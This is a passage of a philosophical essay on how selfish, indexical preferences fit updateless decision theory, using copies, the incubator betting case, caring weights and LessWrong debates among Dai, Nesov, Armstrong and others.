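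Adding detail excludes the strangers, but it can also exclude X. A description that includes X's exact memories on Tuesday does not fit the person who wakes up in X's bed on Wednesday. An agent that used it would spend X's savings on Tuesday night, because it gives no weight to anyone who has to live without them. From Wednesday on, if nobody fits the description, every policy has the same value and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

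A toy calculation shows roughly how severe the conflict is. Suppose that there are eight billion people besides X, that a description is a list of independent yes-or-no features, that half of all people have any given feature, and that X has a 1% chance of losing each one over ten years.

| Features in the list | Mismatches allowed | Strangers expected to fit | Chance that X still fits in ten years |
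|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | about 7,600 | 82% |
| 33 | 0 | about 0.9 | 72% |
| 40 | 0 | about 0.007 | 67% |
| 40 | 3 | about 78 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 | about 0.0000001 | almost 100% |

If X has to match the list exactly, every feature that excludes strangers also makes X more likely to stop matching. But the last row shows that a long list with some tolerance solves both problems, so the objection is weaker than it first seems for ordinary strangers and ordinary ageing.

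The toy model fails when features change together. If X's parents had emigrated before her birth, she might have a different language, education, religion and set of friends, and she could differ from the actual X in more ways than the actual X's sister does. Any tolerance wide enough to include this counterfactual X would then also include the sister. This problem is more serious for UDT than for most theories, because an updateless agent takes into account worlds it knows are not actual. In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent pays can depend on whether such a person counts as X.

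One could instead describe X by her history, as the person who developed from a particular embryo in a particular place. This description still picks her out however much she changes, and it also covers the X whose parents emigrated later in the pregnancy. But it gives up the idea that X is whoever resembles X, and it doesn't help if someone copies her as an adult, since it is unclear whether both copies, or only one, developed from the embryo.

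### Exact copies

Adding detail to the description doesn't help distinguish exact copies. If two copies of X wake in identical rooms, any description of X's body, memories or character that is true of one is true of the other, so D has the same value for both.

Each copy wants a chocolate bar, but there is only one bar, and each knows which room she is in. If the rooms have numbers on their outer doors, a description can still distinguish the copies by their surroundings.

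| Preference | Copy in Room 1 wants the bar to go to | Copy in Room 2 wants the bar to go to |
|---|---|---|
| "Give it to me" | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| "Give it to whoever has X's body and memories" | Either room | Either room |
| "Give it to whoever has X's body and memories and is in Room 1" | Room 1 | Room 1 |

Selfish copies disagree about where the bar should go, but copies with the same built-in description always agree, whatever the description contains. Adding the room number makes the description pick out one copy, but then the copy in Room 2 cares about someone else. We could reproduce the selfish copies' disagreement only by giving the two copies different descriptions, and then they would no longer have the same utility function.

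Lewis's two gods have the same problem even though they aren't copies. "The god on the tallest mountain" fits exactly one of them. But each god has to know which mountain he lives on before he can adopt it as a description of himself.

### Pointing instead of describing

Nesov replied to Dai that an agent doesn't need a description in advance, because it can point to itself. Its goal can refer to something like "this body", and this works because the individual it values is in the same place as the agent. The earlier comparison with a file offset was his, and he added that the offset still refers to the same data if we move the whole computer.

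The pointer avoids most of the failures above. Every human can be born with the same pointer, since it contains nothing about any particular human. It still refers to X after she changes, and a stranger can't fit it by resembling her. It also distinguishes between exact copies, because each copy's pointer leads to her own body.

A pointer also works better than a description when the agent has made a mistake. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter claimed that nobody can include another person's actual utility function in her own, only an estimate of it. Somebody answered that she can include a pointer to it, and that the difference becomes clear if we ask what she would do if she found that her estimate was wrong. We can ask the same question about an agent who cares about herself. Suppose X describes herself as born in Leeds, then finds a certificate showing that she was born in York. If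 her preference uses the description, she should start looking for a similar woman from Leeds. If it uses a pointer, she corrects her belief and carries on looking after herself.

Another reader asked whether the agent must be the person it cares about. It might instead be a device in that person's backpack, or an AI written by a selfish agent to pursue that agent's interests. If X copies "favour this body" into the device, the device will favour itself, just as the copied offset leads to the wrong data. X has to work out what her own pointer refers to and give the device the answer, as a description or an address. She needs this conversion for reasons unrelated to UDT.

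### One pointer in several bodies

Whether Nesov's reply is enough for UDT depends on what happens when an agent judges its policy from a standpoint that covers more than one body with the same pointer.

In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility*, Skalse (2018) describes two copies of an agent with a goal like "gain resources". When the copies share an environment, each pushes it towards states in which that copy has the resources. If a utility function assigns numbers to states of the world, the two copies are optimising different utility functions, even though their code is the same.

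In the comments, Robert Miles traced this to the word "I" in the code, which has no definite referent until someone specifies the agent. Another commenter, Vaniver, imagined clones called Alice and Bob, who fight over money because their pointers lead to different wallets even though they are clones.

Chris van Merwijk argued that agents don't need explicit self-reference for this. He said that two identical worms in different places will also have different utility functions, and he suspected that the same is true of almost all possible agents. A reply objected that, by Skalse's definitions, the worms are optimising the same function through different actions. The answer depends on the worms' goals. If each tries to get food into its own mouth, they want different states of the world, but if each tries to cool the soil they share, they may want the same one. Van Merwijk's suggestion helps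 Nesov's case in one way, since it implies that pointers are simple and common. It also implies that the difficulty for UDT isn't limited to agents with an elaborate idea of themselves.

A pointer is difficult to turn into a caring weight because it takes a body as its input and returns a person, whereas the weight must depend only on the world and the person. If a world contains exactly one body with the pointer, we can make the conversion by giving a weight of 1 to the person that body's pointer leads to. In counterfactual mugging there is one such body on heads and one on tails, so the pointer gives UDT a definite person in each world. The agent then pays, as long as it counts the person on heads as the same individual as the person on tails. Nesov did count counterfactual instances of the individual, and he told Dai that he could see no other difference between their two senses of selfishness.

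In the incubator case, the pointer still leads to one person on heads. On tails there are two bodies, and each one's pointer leads to a different person, so the pointer doesn't determine which of them should have the weight. From the prior standpoint, "the person this pointer leads to" is no more informative than "whoever has this pointer", a description that fits both people. Likewise, the file offset is unambiguous to a program running on one computer, but not to someone who knows only the number and is planning for two computers with different files.

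Commenting on Skalse, cousin_it proposed that a very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before observing anything, to adopt a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies. Each copy's weight would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy. If two copies are equally likely, each has a weight of 1/2, and the agent doesn't mind which of them gets the chocolate bar.

Skalse replied that agents with different preferences generally have a reason to cooperate when enforcing a deal costs less than fighting, so the argument wasn't specific to copies. The commenter thought copies were a much simpler case, because agents with identical code reason identically until they observe something. Van Merwijk objected that an agent might be unable to rewrite its code before processing observations, might not know that it had copies, or might have an architecture that made the change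 difficult. He noted that two human sociopaths couldn't adopt an average of their utility functions without significant changes to their brains. The commenter agreed that he mostly had idealised UDT agents in mind.

The proposal is workable for such agents, but it replaces the pointer instead of keeping it, since neither copy's pointer refers to a weighted sum of two people.

### Learning that one is not X

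Dai confirmed to a reader that he meant "caring about the welfare of a particular individual (that happens to be myself)", and not the same phrase without the parenthesis. A built-in description identifies the individual but omits the fact that this individual is the agent.

An agent converted in this way is like the Alice who goes on working for Alice after learning that she is Beth. The conversion also changes what the agent does while it is still unsure who it is. Suppose an accident in a hospital leaves it not knowing whether it is X or another patient, Y. It can put a chocolate bar in X's locker or in Y's, and each patient will later get whatever is in their own locker. Let r be the probability it assigns to being X. If it is selfish and hasn't converted its preference, it should choose X's locker when r is above 1/2 and Y's locker when r is below 1/2. After the conversion, it should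 choose X's locker whatever r is, even if it is certain that it is Y and won't get the chocolate.

Describing the person to care about helps when an agent doesn't know who it is. Lingens, lost in the library with a built-in preference for Lingens's welfare, could start working for Lingens's benefit as soon as he had read the biography, without learning that he was Lingens. Each of Lewis's two gods could hope for good weather on the tallest mountain, even though only one of them lives there.

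Nesov anticipated this when he suggested concern for a particular individual, adding that the agent with this concern "is not the individual in question". The converted agent cares for X as a loyal guardian would, and it usually lives in X's body.

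## Deciding what copies and non-existence count for

In the incubator case, a pointer leads to two different people if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one of them may not exist. To convert a selfish preference here, we have to decide how much each copy counts and what value to give worlds that don't contain the selfish person.

These decisions determine the most a person should pay for a bet. Suppose everyone the incubator creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Each person must choose before learning how the coin landed or which room she is in, and her utility is proportional to money. The people reason identically, so at any price £x either all of them buy or none do.

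UDT's formula answers this directly for altruists:

- If they add up welfare, buying is worth 0.5(−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x, so they should buy at any price below £2/3.
- If they average welfare, buying is worth 0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − x, so they should buy at any price below £1/2.

The two prices match the two main answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Thirders" think that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, and "halfers" think 1/2. Armstrong takes no side, because people with different probabilities can make the same decisions. If two copies have to vote unanimously, a thirder who takes responsibility for half of the result votes the same way as a halfer who takes responsibility for all of it. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent therefore uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds and acts as if she controlled every decision linked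 to her own.

### The argument for one half

Armstrong derives the altruists' prices from axioms about consistency between copies, but these axioms apply only to copies with the same preferences. He derives the price for selfish copies by comparing them with averaging altruists. A selfish woman who buys the coupon loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. Her copy also gains 1 − x on tails, but she doesn't value that gain. An averaging altruist faces the same worlds with the same probabilities, has the same choices and assigns the same values to the results. Armstrong adds an axiom that agents should decide alike in two situations that match in these ways, and concludes that selfish people should pay up to £1/2.

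He presented the same argument in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), where the commenter Manfred found a problem with the axiom. Suppose a second coin spreads the people over four equally likely worlds. There is one person if the coins land heads-heads, nobody if they land heads-tails, and one person in each of the two worlds where the first coin lands tails. An averaging altruist now values the coupon at 0.25(−x) + 0.25(0) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x, so would pay up to £2/3. The only change is that the two people on tails no longer share a world.

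Armstrong responded by tightening the axiom so that two situations match only if they have the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each. This blocks Manfred's comparison but doesn't explain why a selfish woman should care whether her copy is in her own world or another possible one.

### The ticket in Room 1

In a comment under Armstrong's first post on the theory, Dai asked how much a selfish woman should pay for a ticket worth $1 on heads after learning that she is in Room 1. That room is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails. If she pays x dollars, she gains 1 − x on heads and loses x on tails, so the argument for one half sets her maximum price at $0.50, the same as before she learned her room. Dai thought at least one of these prices had to be wrong, because otherwise someone could make her lose money with certainty.

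The price of a heads ticket ought to rise when she learns that she is in Room 1. The incubator uses Room 2 only on tails, so learning this rules out one of the situations in which the ticket is worthless.

Dai didn't list the trades that would exploit her, but the following set would. Each ticket pays $1. One pays if she is in Room 2. The averaging calculation makes it worth $0.25 to her, since it pays nothing on heads and an average of $0.50 per person on tails.

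| Purchase | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads tickets at $0.50 each, before she learns her room | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| One Room 2 ticket at $0.25, before she learns her room | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | +$0.75 |
| Two tails tickets at $0.50 each, if she learns that she is in Room 1 | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | no purchase |
| Total | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |

At these prices she is indifferent to each purchase. If each ticket were one cent cheaper, she would want to buy them all, and she would still lose at least $0.20 whatever happened.

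Armstrong replied that telling a selfish woman her room changes her utility as well as her information. Before she knows, she values the tails world at the average of the outcomes in the two rooms, but afterwards only Room 1 matters to her. Suppose she plans in advance to buy the heads ticket if she is in Room 1. On heads she gains 1 − x, and on tails she has an even chance of losing x, so the plan is worth 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5(−x/2), which is positive for any price below $2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, her limit falls to $0.50. Armstrong concluded that she should pay up to $2/3 if she keeps to her plan, and that she may be open to exploitation if she doesn't.

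The plan protects her because someone who keeps to it values a tails ticket in Room 1 at only $1/3, and so refuses the last two purchases in the table. But she is acting on an average over two people even after learning which of them she is, and a selfish person wouldn't describe her own motives that way.

Dai argued the point further with a case in which nobody's existence is in doubt. An experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one person the opposite. You hear "heads". Intuitively, you should be willing to pay almost $0.99 for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But some people hear "heads" whichever way the coin lands. If you average over only the people who hear it, a ticket bought at price x gains 1 − x on heads and loses x on tails. You would then pay at most $0.50, as if you had heard nothing. Dai added that someone who reasoned this way would learn from evidence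 only when it completely ruled out a possible world, and so would never learn anything in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen does happen somewhere.

Armstrong averaged over all 100 people instead and got 0.5 × 0.99(1 − x) + 0.5 × 0.01(−x), which is positive for any price x below $0.99. Both calculations are correct, but they average over different groups. The sensible answer comes from the group that includes people who heard "tails", although you know you aren't one of them. So if we convert a selfish preference by averaging, we have to choose the group from the prior standpoint and not change it afterwards.

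### The gnomes

The LessWrong user Beluga (2014) argued in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that Armstrong's price for selfish agents was wrong, and that they should pay up to 2/3.

Beluga first considered a benevolent creator who builds a maximum price into the people the incubator makes. This gives the right prices for altruists, because the creator can share their goal. It doesn't work for selfish people, whose goals conflict. So Beluga put a gnome in each room before the coin toss. The gnome doesn't know which room he is in. When a human appears in his room, he adopts her goal and advises her.

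For the gnome, this is an ordinary problem about evidence. There is a probability of 1/4 that the coin lands heads and a human appears in his room, a probability of 1/4 that it lands heads and his room stays empty, and a probability of 1/2 that it lands tails, in which case a human always appears. If he sees a human, the probability of tails is 2/3. In a comment, another user, lackofcheese, calculated the value of his advice from before the toss:

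0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x

This is positive for any price below £2/3. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish human to ignore this advice.

The same method can give altruists bad advice. If the gnome cares about the total money of all humans, but only when there is one in his room, he calculates 0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) and recommends paying up to £4/5. The right limit for altruists who add up welfare is £2/3. The zero is wrong because an altruist would want the gnome in the empty room to care about the human in the other room, who has just lost x. Replacing the zero with −x gives the correct limit. For a selfish human, lackofcheese argued, the zero is correct, since she doesn't care what happens in a world where she doesn't exist.

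Armstrong tested this by changing only the gnome who sees nobody on heads.

| Attitude of the gnome in the empty room | Value of advising "buy" | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.25(0) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Adopts the goal of the closest human | 0.25(−x) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) | 1/2 |
| Hates the human in the other room | 0.25(x) + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) | 1 |

He suspected that the gnomes' motives were producing the result. Beluga and lackofcheese answered that a selfish human should follow a gnome only if the gnome agrees with the human about every world, including those where the human doesn't exist, and that only the indifferent gnome meets this condition. This is a good reply if selfish people are indifferent to worlds where they don't exist. Armstrong then proposed dropping the gnomes. He noted that in his 2011 comparison he had checked that selfish people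 and averaging altruists assign the same values to worlds in which they exist, but had not checked the worlds in which they don't.

### Jack and Roger

Later in 2014, Armstrong restated the argument without gnomes, calling the two people created on tails Jack and Roger. On heads, the incubator is equally likely to create either of them. Two versions of Jack, both of whom would call themselves selfish, can then value the coupon as follows.

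| Situation | Probability | Jack cares only about Jack | Jack cares about whoever is closest to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Jack exists and buys | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, Roger exists and buys | 1/4 | **0** | **−x** |
| Tails, both exist and buy | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Nobody buys | – | 0 | 0 |

The two versions of Jack disagree only about the second row. The first values the coupon at 0.25(−x) + 0.25(0) + 0.5(1 − x), so he will pay up to £2/3. The second values it at 0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x), so he will pay up to £1/2.

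The people in the original problem are exactly alike, and "Jack" and "Roger" are just labels, but Armstrong pointed out that the names make the first version look like the obvious one. If someone told you that your friend was a perfect copy, and that the original had never existed, would you treat him differently? A selfish person might likewise see no difference between a world that contains her and one that contains an exact copy of her instead. Armstrong compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, on which the person who continues you most closely is you.

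lackofcheese was bothered that, under this rule, Jack cares about people like himself only when he is absent. He questioned why Jack ignores Roger on tails if likeness is what matters, and what Jack should do if two people are equally close to him. Armstrong answered that the rule describes a possible set of values, which nobody is obliged to have. For the world with two copies, he suggested that an agent with a selfish utility function could simply favour the body it is in. An updateless agent can't use this suggestion as it stands, for the same reason that it can't use a pointer, so it has to either name Jack or treat the two alike.

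Beluga also argued for £1/2 with the example of an egoist who rejects likeness altogether. She would pay in counterfactual mugging because the person who gains and the person who pays share an earlier self. The incubator's possible people have no earlier self in common, so she feels no closer to the person who would have been in her room had the coin landed differently than to the person next door, and she thinks she should decide as an averaging altruist does. But lackofcheese replied that, as long as she doesn't know how the coin landed, she still has to decide how much to care about each person she might be. Her price of £1/2 requires giving the people on heads and the people on tails the same total weight, which the lack of a shared past does not justify.

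Armstrong also had another argument that selfish people pay £1/2. He sometimes modelled selfishness as an equal mixture of adding-up altruism and hatred, since caring about your copy and hating her cancel out. On heads, he reasoned, the altruist and the hater each lose x. On tails, the altruist gains 2(1 − x) and the hater gains nothing, because her copy's gain cancels her own. The mixture is worth −x on heads and 1 − x on tails, which again gives £1/2. But if Jack hates Roger in every world, including the one where only Roger exists, then Roger's loss in that world counts as a gain of x for Jack. This cancels the altruist's loss there, and the mixture leads to £2/3. So this argument also depends on the second row of the table.

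### Prices under four rules

We can use caring weights to calculate the price for any of these conversions. Let H be the average total weight of the people who exist on heads, and T the total weight of those who exist on tails. Buying the coupon at price x is worth 0.5 × H(−x) + 0.5 × T(1 − x), so the highest acceptable price is T/(H + T).

The table also gives the prices of Dai's heads ticket under each rule, calculated from the prior standpoint. In the first two rows, Jack is equally likely to be in either room if the coin lands tails.

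| Rule | H | T | Tails coupon | Heads ticket, room unknown | Heads ticket, in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care about Jack by name | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Care about whoever is closest to Jack | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Add up all copies | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average all copies | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Under all four rules, the price of the heads ticket rises when the buyer learns she is in Room 1, so the woman Dai described, who pays 1/2 both times, isn't following any of them. An updateless agent that follows one of these rules can't be exploited by the trades above, because all four assign a negative value to any plan on which everybody loses money in every world.

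In the 2017 revision of his paper, Armstrong splits selfishness into a physical kind, with a price of 2/3, and a psychological kind, with a price of 1/2, which correspond to the first two rows. Anyone who applies this distinction consistently can answer Dai, but the paper doesn't discuss Dai's ticket.

If Roger resembles Jack imperfectly, the highest price falls in between. Suppose Jack gives Roger a weight of s when Jack himself doesn't exist. Then H is (1 + s)/2, and the highest price is 2/(3 + s), or about 0.57 if s is 1/2.

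The price for someone who cares about Jack by name also depends on whom the incubator would have created on heads. If it creates Jack with probability q, then H is q and Jack's price is 1/(1 + q). The price is 2/3 when q is 1/2, and it falls to 1/2, the halfers' price, when the incubator always creates Jack on heads. The original description of the case doesn't specify q, so the first rule alone doesn't determine the price.

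This has large consequences in the presumptuous philosopher case, where two theories of the universe are equally likely before anyone considers their own existence. In Armstrong's revised paper, one universe contains a single philosopher of a certain kind and the other contains a trillion trillion. Without looking at any physical evidence, the philosopher wants to bet at enormous odds that he is in the larger universe. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, because he wins only once, however many others also win.

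That is correct for the psychological kind of selfishness. But suppose the philosopher cares about himself by name, and the single philosopher in the smaller universe could equally have been any of the N in the larger one. Then H is 1/N, and he will pay up to N/(N + 1) for a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large. When N is a trillion trillion, this is almost the whole pound. Beluga accepted that selfish people who pay 2/3 in the incubator case seem committed to such bets, but didn't think this was a strong objection. The objection is weaker than it looks if there is a fixed list of possible philosophers from which the smaller universe draws one at random. Without such a list, "he might not have existed" has no definite probability.

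### Adding up copies or averaging them

The last two rules treat all copies alike, so they differ only about whether more copies make an outcome matter more. Armstrong gave an example in favour of averaging. In it, you are a mind running on several computers, and you are about to eat a chocolate bar and stub your toe. The computers run exactly the same program, so they all have the same experiences, but the number of computers can change from moment to moment. Someone who adds up copies should pay to have more computers running during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe, even though they will never notice the difference, while someone who averages copies shouldn't. Lackofcheese would pay if the copies could be told apart, but found the case of exact copies harder.

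If we count machines, we also have to decide what counts as one machine. Another commenter imagined a mind running on a machine with large transistors and thick wires. Someone could slice this machine lengthwise into two thinner ones that run the same program. If there is one person before the slicing and two afterwards, adding up copies doubles the value of a pleasant afternoon, although nobody's experience has changed. We could weight people by the thickness of their wires so that slicing makes no difference, but then a mind on thick wires counts for more than the same mind on thin ones.

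Averaging has its own difficulty, which is deciding whom to include. The same commenter noted that an altruist who averages over the living would feed one copy to alligators if the others gained from it. Suppose four copies each have a welfare of 10, and sacrificing one would raise the other three to 11. The average among the survivors rises from 10 to 11. But a selfish person who might be any of the four has a 1/4 chance of dying. If death counts as zero, her expected welfare falls from 10 to 8.25. To represent a selfish preference, the average has to include everyone she might have been, with each person's weight fixed at 1/4 whether or not that person survives.

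### A price that changes with a name

Lackofcheese combined two of the ideas above in one agent. She cares only about her own happiness, averaged over everyone in a world who could be her as far as she knows, and she ignores worlds in which she doesn't exist. Tails has a probability of one half, and Jack existing alone and Roger existing alone each have a probability of one quarter.

Before she learns her name, she exists in all three cases. On heads she loses x, and on tails the average gain is 1 − x, so she pays up to £1/2. If she then learns her name is Jack, she drops the case in which only Roger exists. Tails is then twice as likely as heads, so she pays up to £2/3. She also pays up to £2/3 if she learns her name is Roger.

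She therefore knows beforehand that her price will rise, whatever she learns. She refuses the coupon at £0.55, although she would accept it once she learned her name, whichever it was. Someone can also easily take money from her, because she will sell a tails coupon for £0.51 before learning her name and buy it back for £0.66 afterwards, losing £0.15 for certain.

Armstrong at first thought that linked decisions would remove the problem. An updateless agent sticks to its original price. In counterfactual mugging, it may regret this in the actual world, but its gain in another world makes up for that. lackofcheese pointed out that no other world makes up for the regret here. Jack regrets refusing the coupon at £0.55, and he would regret it just as much if he had turned out to be Roger.

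Armstrong then traced the fault to the agent's utilities. "Heads" covers two possible worlds, one with only Jack and one with only Roger. If the agent knows she is Jack and buys the coupon, the first world is worth −x to her and the second is worth nothing. The two worlds are equally likely, and a gamble between worlds should be worth the average of their values, so heads should be worth −x/2. But before she learns her name, she values heads at −x, so her preferences don't form a utility function over worlds. If we change the value of heads to −x/2 and leave tails at 1 − x, she pays £2/3 both before and after learning her name.

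This reply is convincing because it applies the independence axiom between different possible worlds, where everyone in the debate accepts it. The drawback is that the description lackofcheese gave is a natural way to express a selfish preference and sounds no less reasonable than the four rules. Lackofcheese also pointed out that the usual halfer rule for probabilities ignores worlds in which one doesn't exist, just as this agent does. Armstrong took that as a further reason to do without such probabilities.

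### The value of a world without oneself

The first rule in the table gives a value of zero to the world in which Jack doesn't exist. Armstrong called this value an arbitrary constant, C, and set it to zero for convenience. In the coupon case, its size makes no difference:

- Buying is worth 0.25C + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x).
- Refusing is worth 0.25C.

The constant C appears in both lines and cancels, because buying a coupon doesn't affect who exists. When the agent's choice does affect whether he exists, what he should do can depend on C, as lackofcheese noted.

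Suppose Jack exists with probability 1/2, and his life would be worth 10 to him. A policy would make his existence certain but reduce the value of his life by 1.

| Value of C | Adopt the policy | Don't adopt it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Adopt |
| 8 | 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 | Indifferent |
| 10 | 9 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | Don't adopt |

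More generally, suppose a policy raises the probability that a person exists from p to q but lowers the value of his life from v to v − k. If C is the value of not existing, the policy is worth adopting when (q − p)(v − C) is greater than qk. The lower C is, the more value someone should give up to make sure that he exists.

Complete indifference to what happens in worlds where Jack doesn't exist doesn't determine C. It means that all those worlds have the same value for him, but leaves open how that value compares with the value of his life. With the same indifference, he could set C to 0, which treats non-existence like a life with nothing good or bad in it (if that is where his scale has its zero), or to 10, which makes non-existence as good for him as the life in the example.

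The other rules also need such a constant, though less often. Someone who cares about whoever is closest to Jack can use Roger's welfare when Jack doesn't exist, but still needs a value for worlds in which nobody resembles Jack. The average over all copies is undefined when there are none, because it is zero divided by zero. Beluga noticed this problem for the time before the incubator creates anyone, and stipulated a value of zero there.

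### Whether one kind of selfishness is correct

Armstrong concluded from the disagreement between the two versions of Jack that "selfish" is only a partial definition. A person who says she values her own future happiness has described what she wants in worlds where she has one future and nobody copies her. The rules all agree about those worlds, but they extend her preference in different ways to worlds she never had in mind. Armstrong thought it pointless to argue about which extension is correct.

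He connected this with theories of personal identity. Each theory yields a selfish utility function if the agent cares about exactly those people whom the theory counts as her. On a psychological theory, you are whoever inherits your memories and character. Someone whose values match that theory would happily enter a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original. Someone whose values match a bodily theory might refuse. Caring about Jack by name still doesn't specify which future people count as Jack. In the most extreme version none do, and Jack would jump off a cliff knowing that somebody else would hit the ground.

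Armstrong thinks some puzzles about identity disappear when we treat them as questions about values. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers being a lawyer but nothing about being a student. If shared memory makes people identical, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman isn't the student, which is a contradiction. It isn't contradictory for the student to care about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer. But the two then have different utility functions, and an updateless agent that judges a policy for the whole life needs a single one, so it still has to choose between them or combine them.

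A commenter who admired Armstrong's argument denied that it makes all extensions equally good. Early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds might disagree about whether a penguin is one, and their agreement about the earlier cases wouldn't settle the question. There may still be a best answer, because one way of extending the word may be much more natural than the others.

The commenter is right that disagreement over new cases doesn't show that every answer is equally good. Some conversions are worse than others. If an agent's price depends on learning her name, her preferences don't work as a utility function, and an average that leaves out the dead misrepresents the risk a selfish person takes. But while biologists can study a penguin's ancestry and anatomy, it isn't obvious what one could study to find out whether Jack should care about Roger in a world without Jack.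 Armstrong mentions one possible standard, which is whether an agent would keep a selfish preference if she could rewrite it. That standard can't decide between £2/3 and £1/2, because both versions of Jack have fixed utility functions over worlds and neither has a reason to change.

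## Leaving the preference indexical and counting the cost

Each rule for copies replaces "me" with something else, and a selfish person may feel that none of the replacements is what she wanted. She could instead leave the "I" in her preference. Two of the three designs for a selfish agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* do this: the utility function over perceptions, and the one that changes as the agent makes observations. Dai noted that neither is reflectively consistent, so an agent of either kind has reason to rewrite itself. We can work out what it loses if it doesn't rewrite itself.

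### A utility function over perceptions

Dai's example of an agent with a perception-determined utility function is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers the computer programs that might be generating its inputs and gives more weight to simpler ones. It discards any program that contradicts its observations, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, which is one of its inputs.

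A perception-based design makes an agent selfish without telling it who it is, because the agent receives only its own inputs. One commenter thought human selfishness was no more mysterious than this, since you are connected to your own nervous system, feel only your own pleasures and pains, and tend to care only about those. Dai replied that this was the same as his perception-based design, and that it led to other problems.

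A perception-determined utility function also isn't quite what most people mean by looking after themselves. Another commenter wrote that he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near his childhood home, although he couldn't see it. He meant the actual number, because if he cared only about how many ducks he believed were there, he would just drug himself. An agent with a perception-determined utility function can't distinguish what is true from what it perceives in this way, even about its own body. It has no reason to mind losing a leg if its inputs continue as though the leg were still there.

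Dai wrote that such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The comments support this with a simplified AIXI that considers two environments, one for each side of the coin, and discards the heads environment when it observes tails.

It is less clear whether the real AIXI would refuse. Its hypotheses are about programs that produce inputs, and nobody in the discussion could say how Omega would explain the offer in those terms. Many programs produce the observation "tails", and the ones that model the offer properly might favour paying. AIXI is also uncomputable while all its hypotheses are computable, so it can't represent itself in any world it considers. An agent whose theory favoured paying would reach the same answer each time it recalculated, so recalculating its action at every step would not stop AIXI from committing to pay, contrary to another participant's suggestion. The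 simplified agent refuses because it has discarded the environment in which paying would have earned it something.

Copying causes a different difficulty because it turns one stream of inputs into two. The utility function gives a value to each stream but doesn't determine which will be "mine", so the agent needs a probability of becoming each copy. Dai had found this kind of probability hard to make sense of in 2009.

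### Caring about fewer people with each observation

Dai's other indexical design is a variant of UDT. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and whenever it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Once the agent has observed o, the caring weight c_i(w) is 1 if person i has observed o in world w, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of the worlds don't change.

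Suppose two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room. The person in the red room can take $1 or send $3 to the person in the blue room.

| State of the agent | Take $1 | Send $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Has not looked, cares about both people | 1 | 3 |
| Has seen red, cares only about people who have seen red | 1 | 0 |

Before looking at the walls, the agent wants whoever is in the red room to send the money. After seeing red, it takes the dollar. Its caring weights have changed, but it has learned nothing about the world, since it already knew that one room was red and the other blue.

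The design imitates conditioning without changing any probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, nobody in the heads world has seen tails, so an agent that has seen tails gives everyone in the heads world a weight of zero. It then refuses to pay, as it would if it had given that world a probability of zero.

The imitation is exact if at most one person in each world makes the observation. Worlds where nobody makes it get no weight, and the others keep their relative weights. If several people in a world make the same observation, they all count. In the incubator case, before anyone learns her room, one person counts if the coin lands heads and two count if it lands tails, so the agent will pay up to £2/3 for the tails coupon. When it sees that it is in Room 1, one person counts either way, and its limit falls to £1/2. A selfish thirder who conditions on her evidence has the same two limits.

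This agent is therefore selfish only because its observations soon become unique. If it woke beside an exact copy in an identical room, it would share its chocolate until it read the number on its door. This is a strange kind of egoism, but it matches ordinary egoism well in a world without copies, where everyone has a different history of observations.

An agent of this kind can easily become stable. Dai observed that it would decide to freeze its utility function, because a future self with its present caring weights will serve those weights better than one with narrower weights. It would still favor the people it cared about when it froze the function, but nothing it saw later could make it stop caring about any of them.

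### Updating and indexicality

Dai argued that both designs are unstable because both refuse the counterfactual mugger. A reply to his 2023 post on the puzzles of decision theory pointed out that non-indexical values aren't reflectively consistent either in an agent that updates, since even a completely unselfish agent refuses the mugger if it conditions on its evidence.

Suppose a woman wants only for a malaria charity to have as much money as possible, and Omega makes its offer about the charity's account. Before the toss she wants to be someone who pays, but after tails she refuses. Her preference contains no "I", so indexicality can't have caused this inconsistency.

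In the 2011 discussion, a commenter who didn't think counterfactual mugging had a right answer asked whether it was the only objection to the perception-based design. The reply was the copying case. In that case, the egoist wants the chooser to give away two units of pleasure, but once it is the chooser, it takes one unit for itself. The case involves no coin and nothing to learn about which world is actual. An altruist who adds up pleasure prefers the two units throughout.

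| | Conditions on which world is actual | Keeps the prior probabilities of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal preference | Refuses Omega; wants the two units throughout | Pays Omega; wants the two units throughout |
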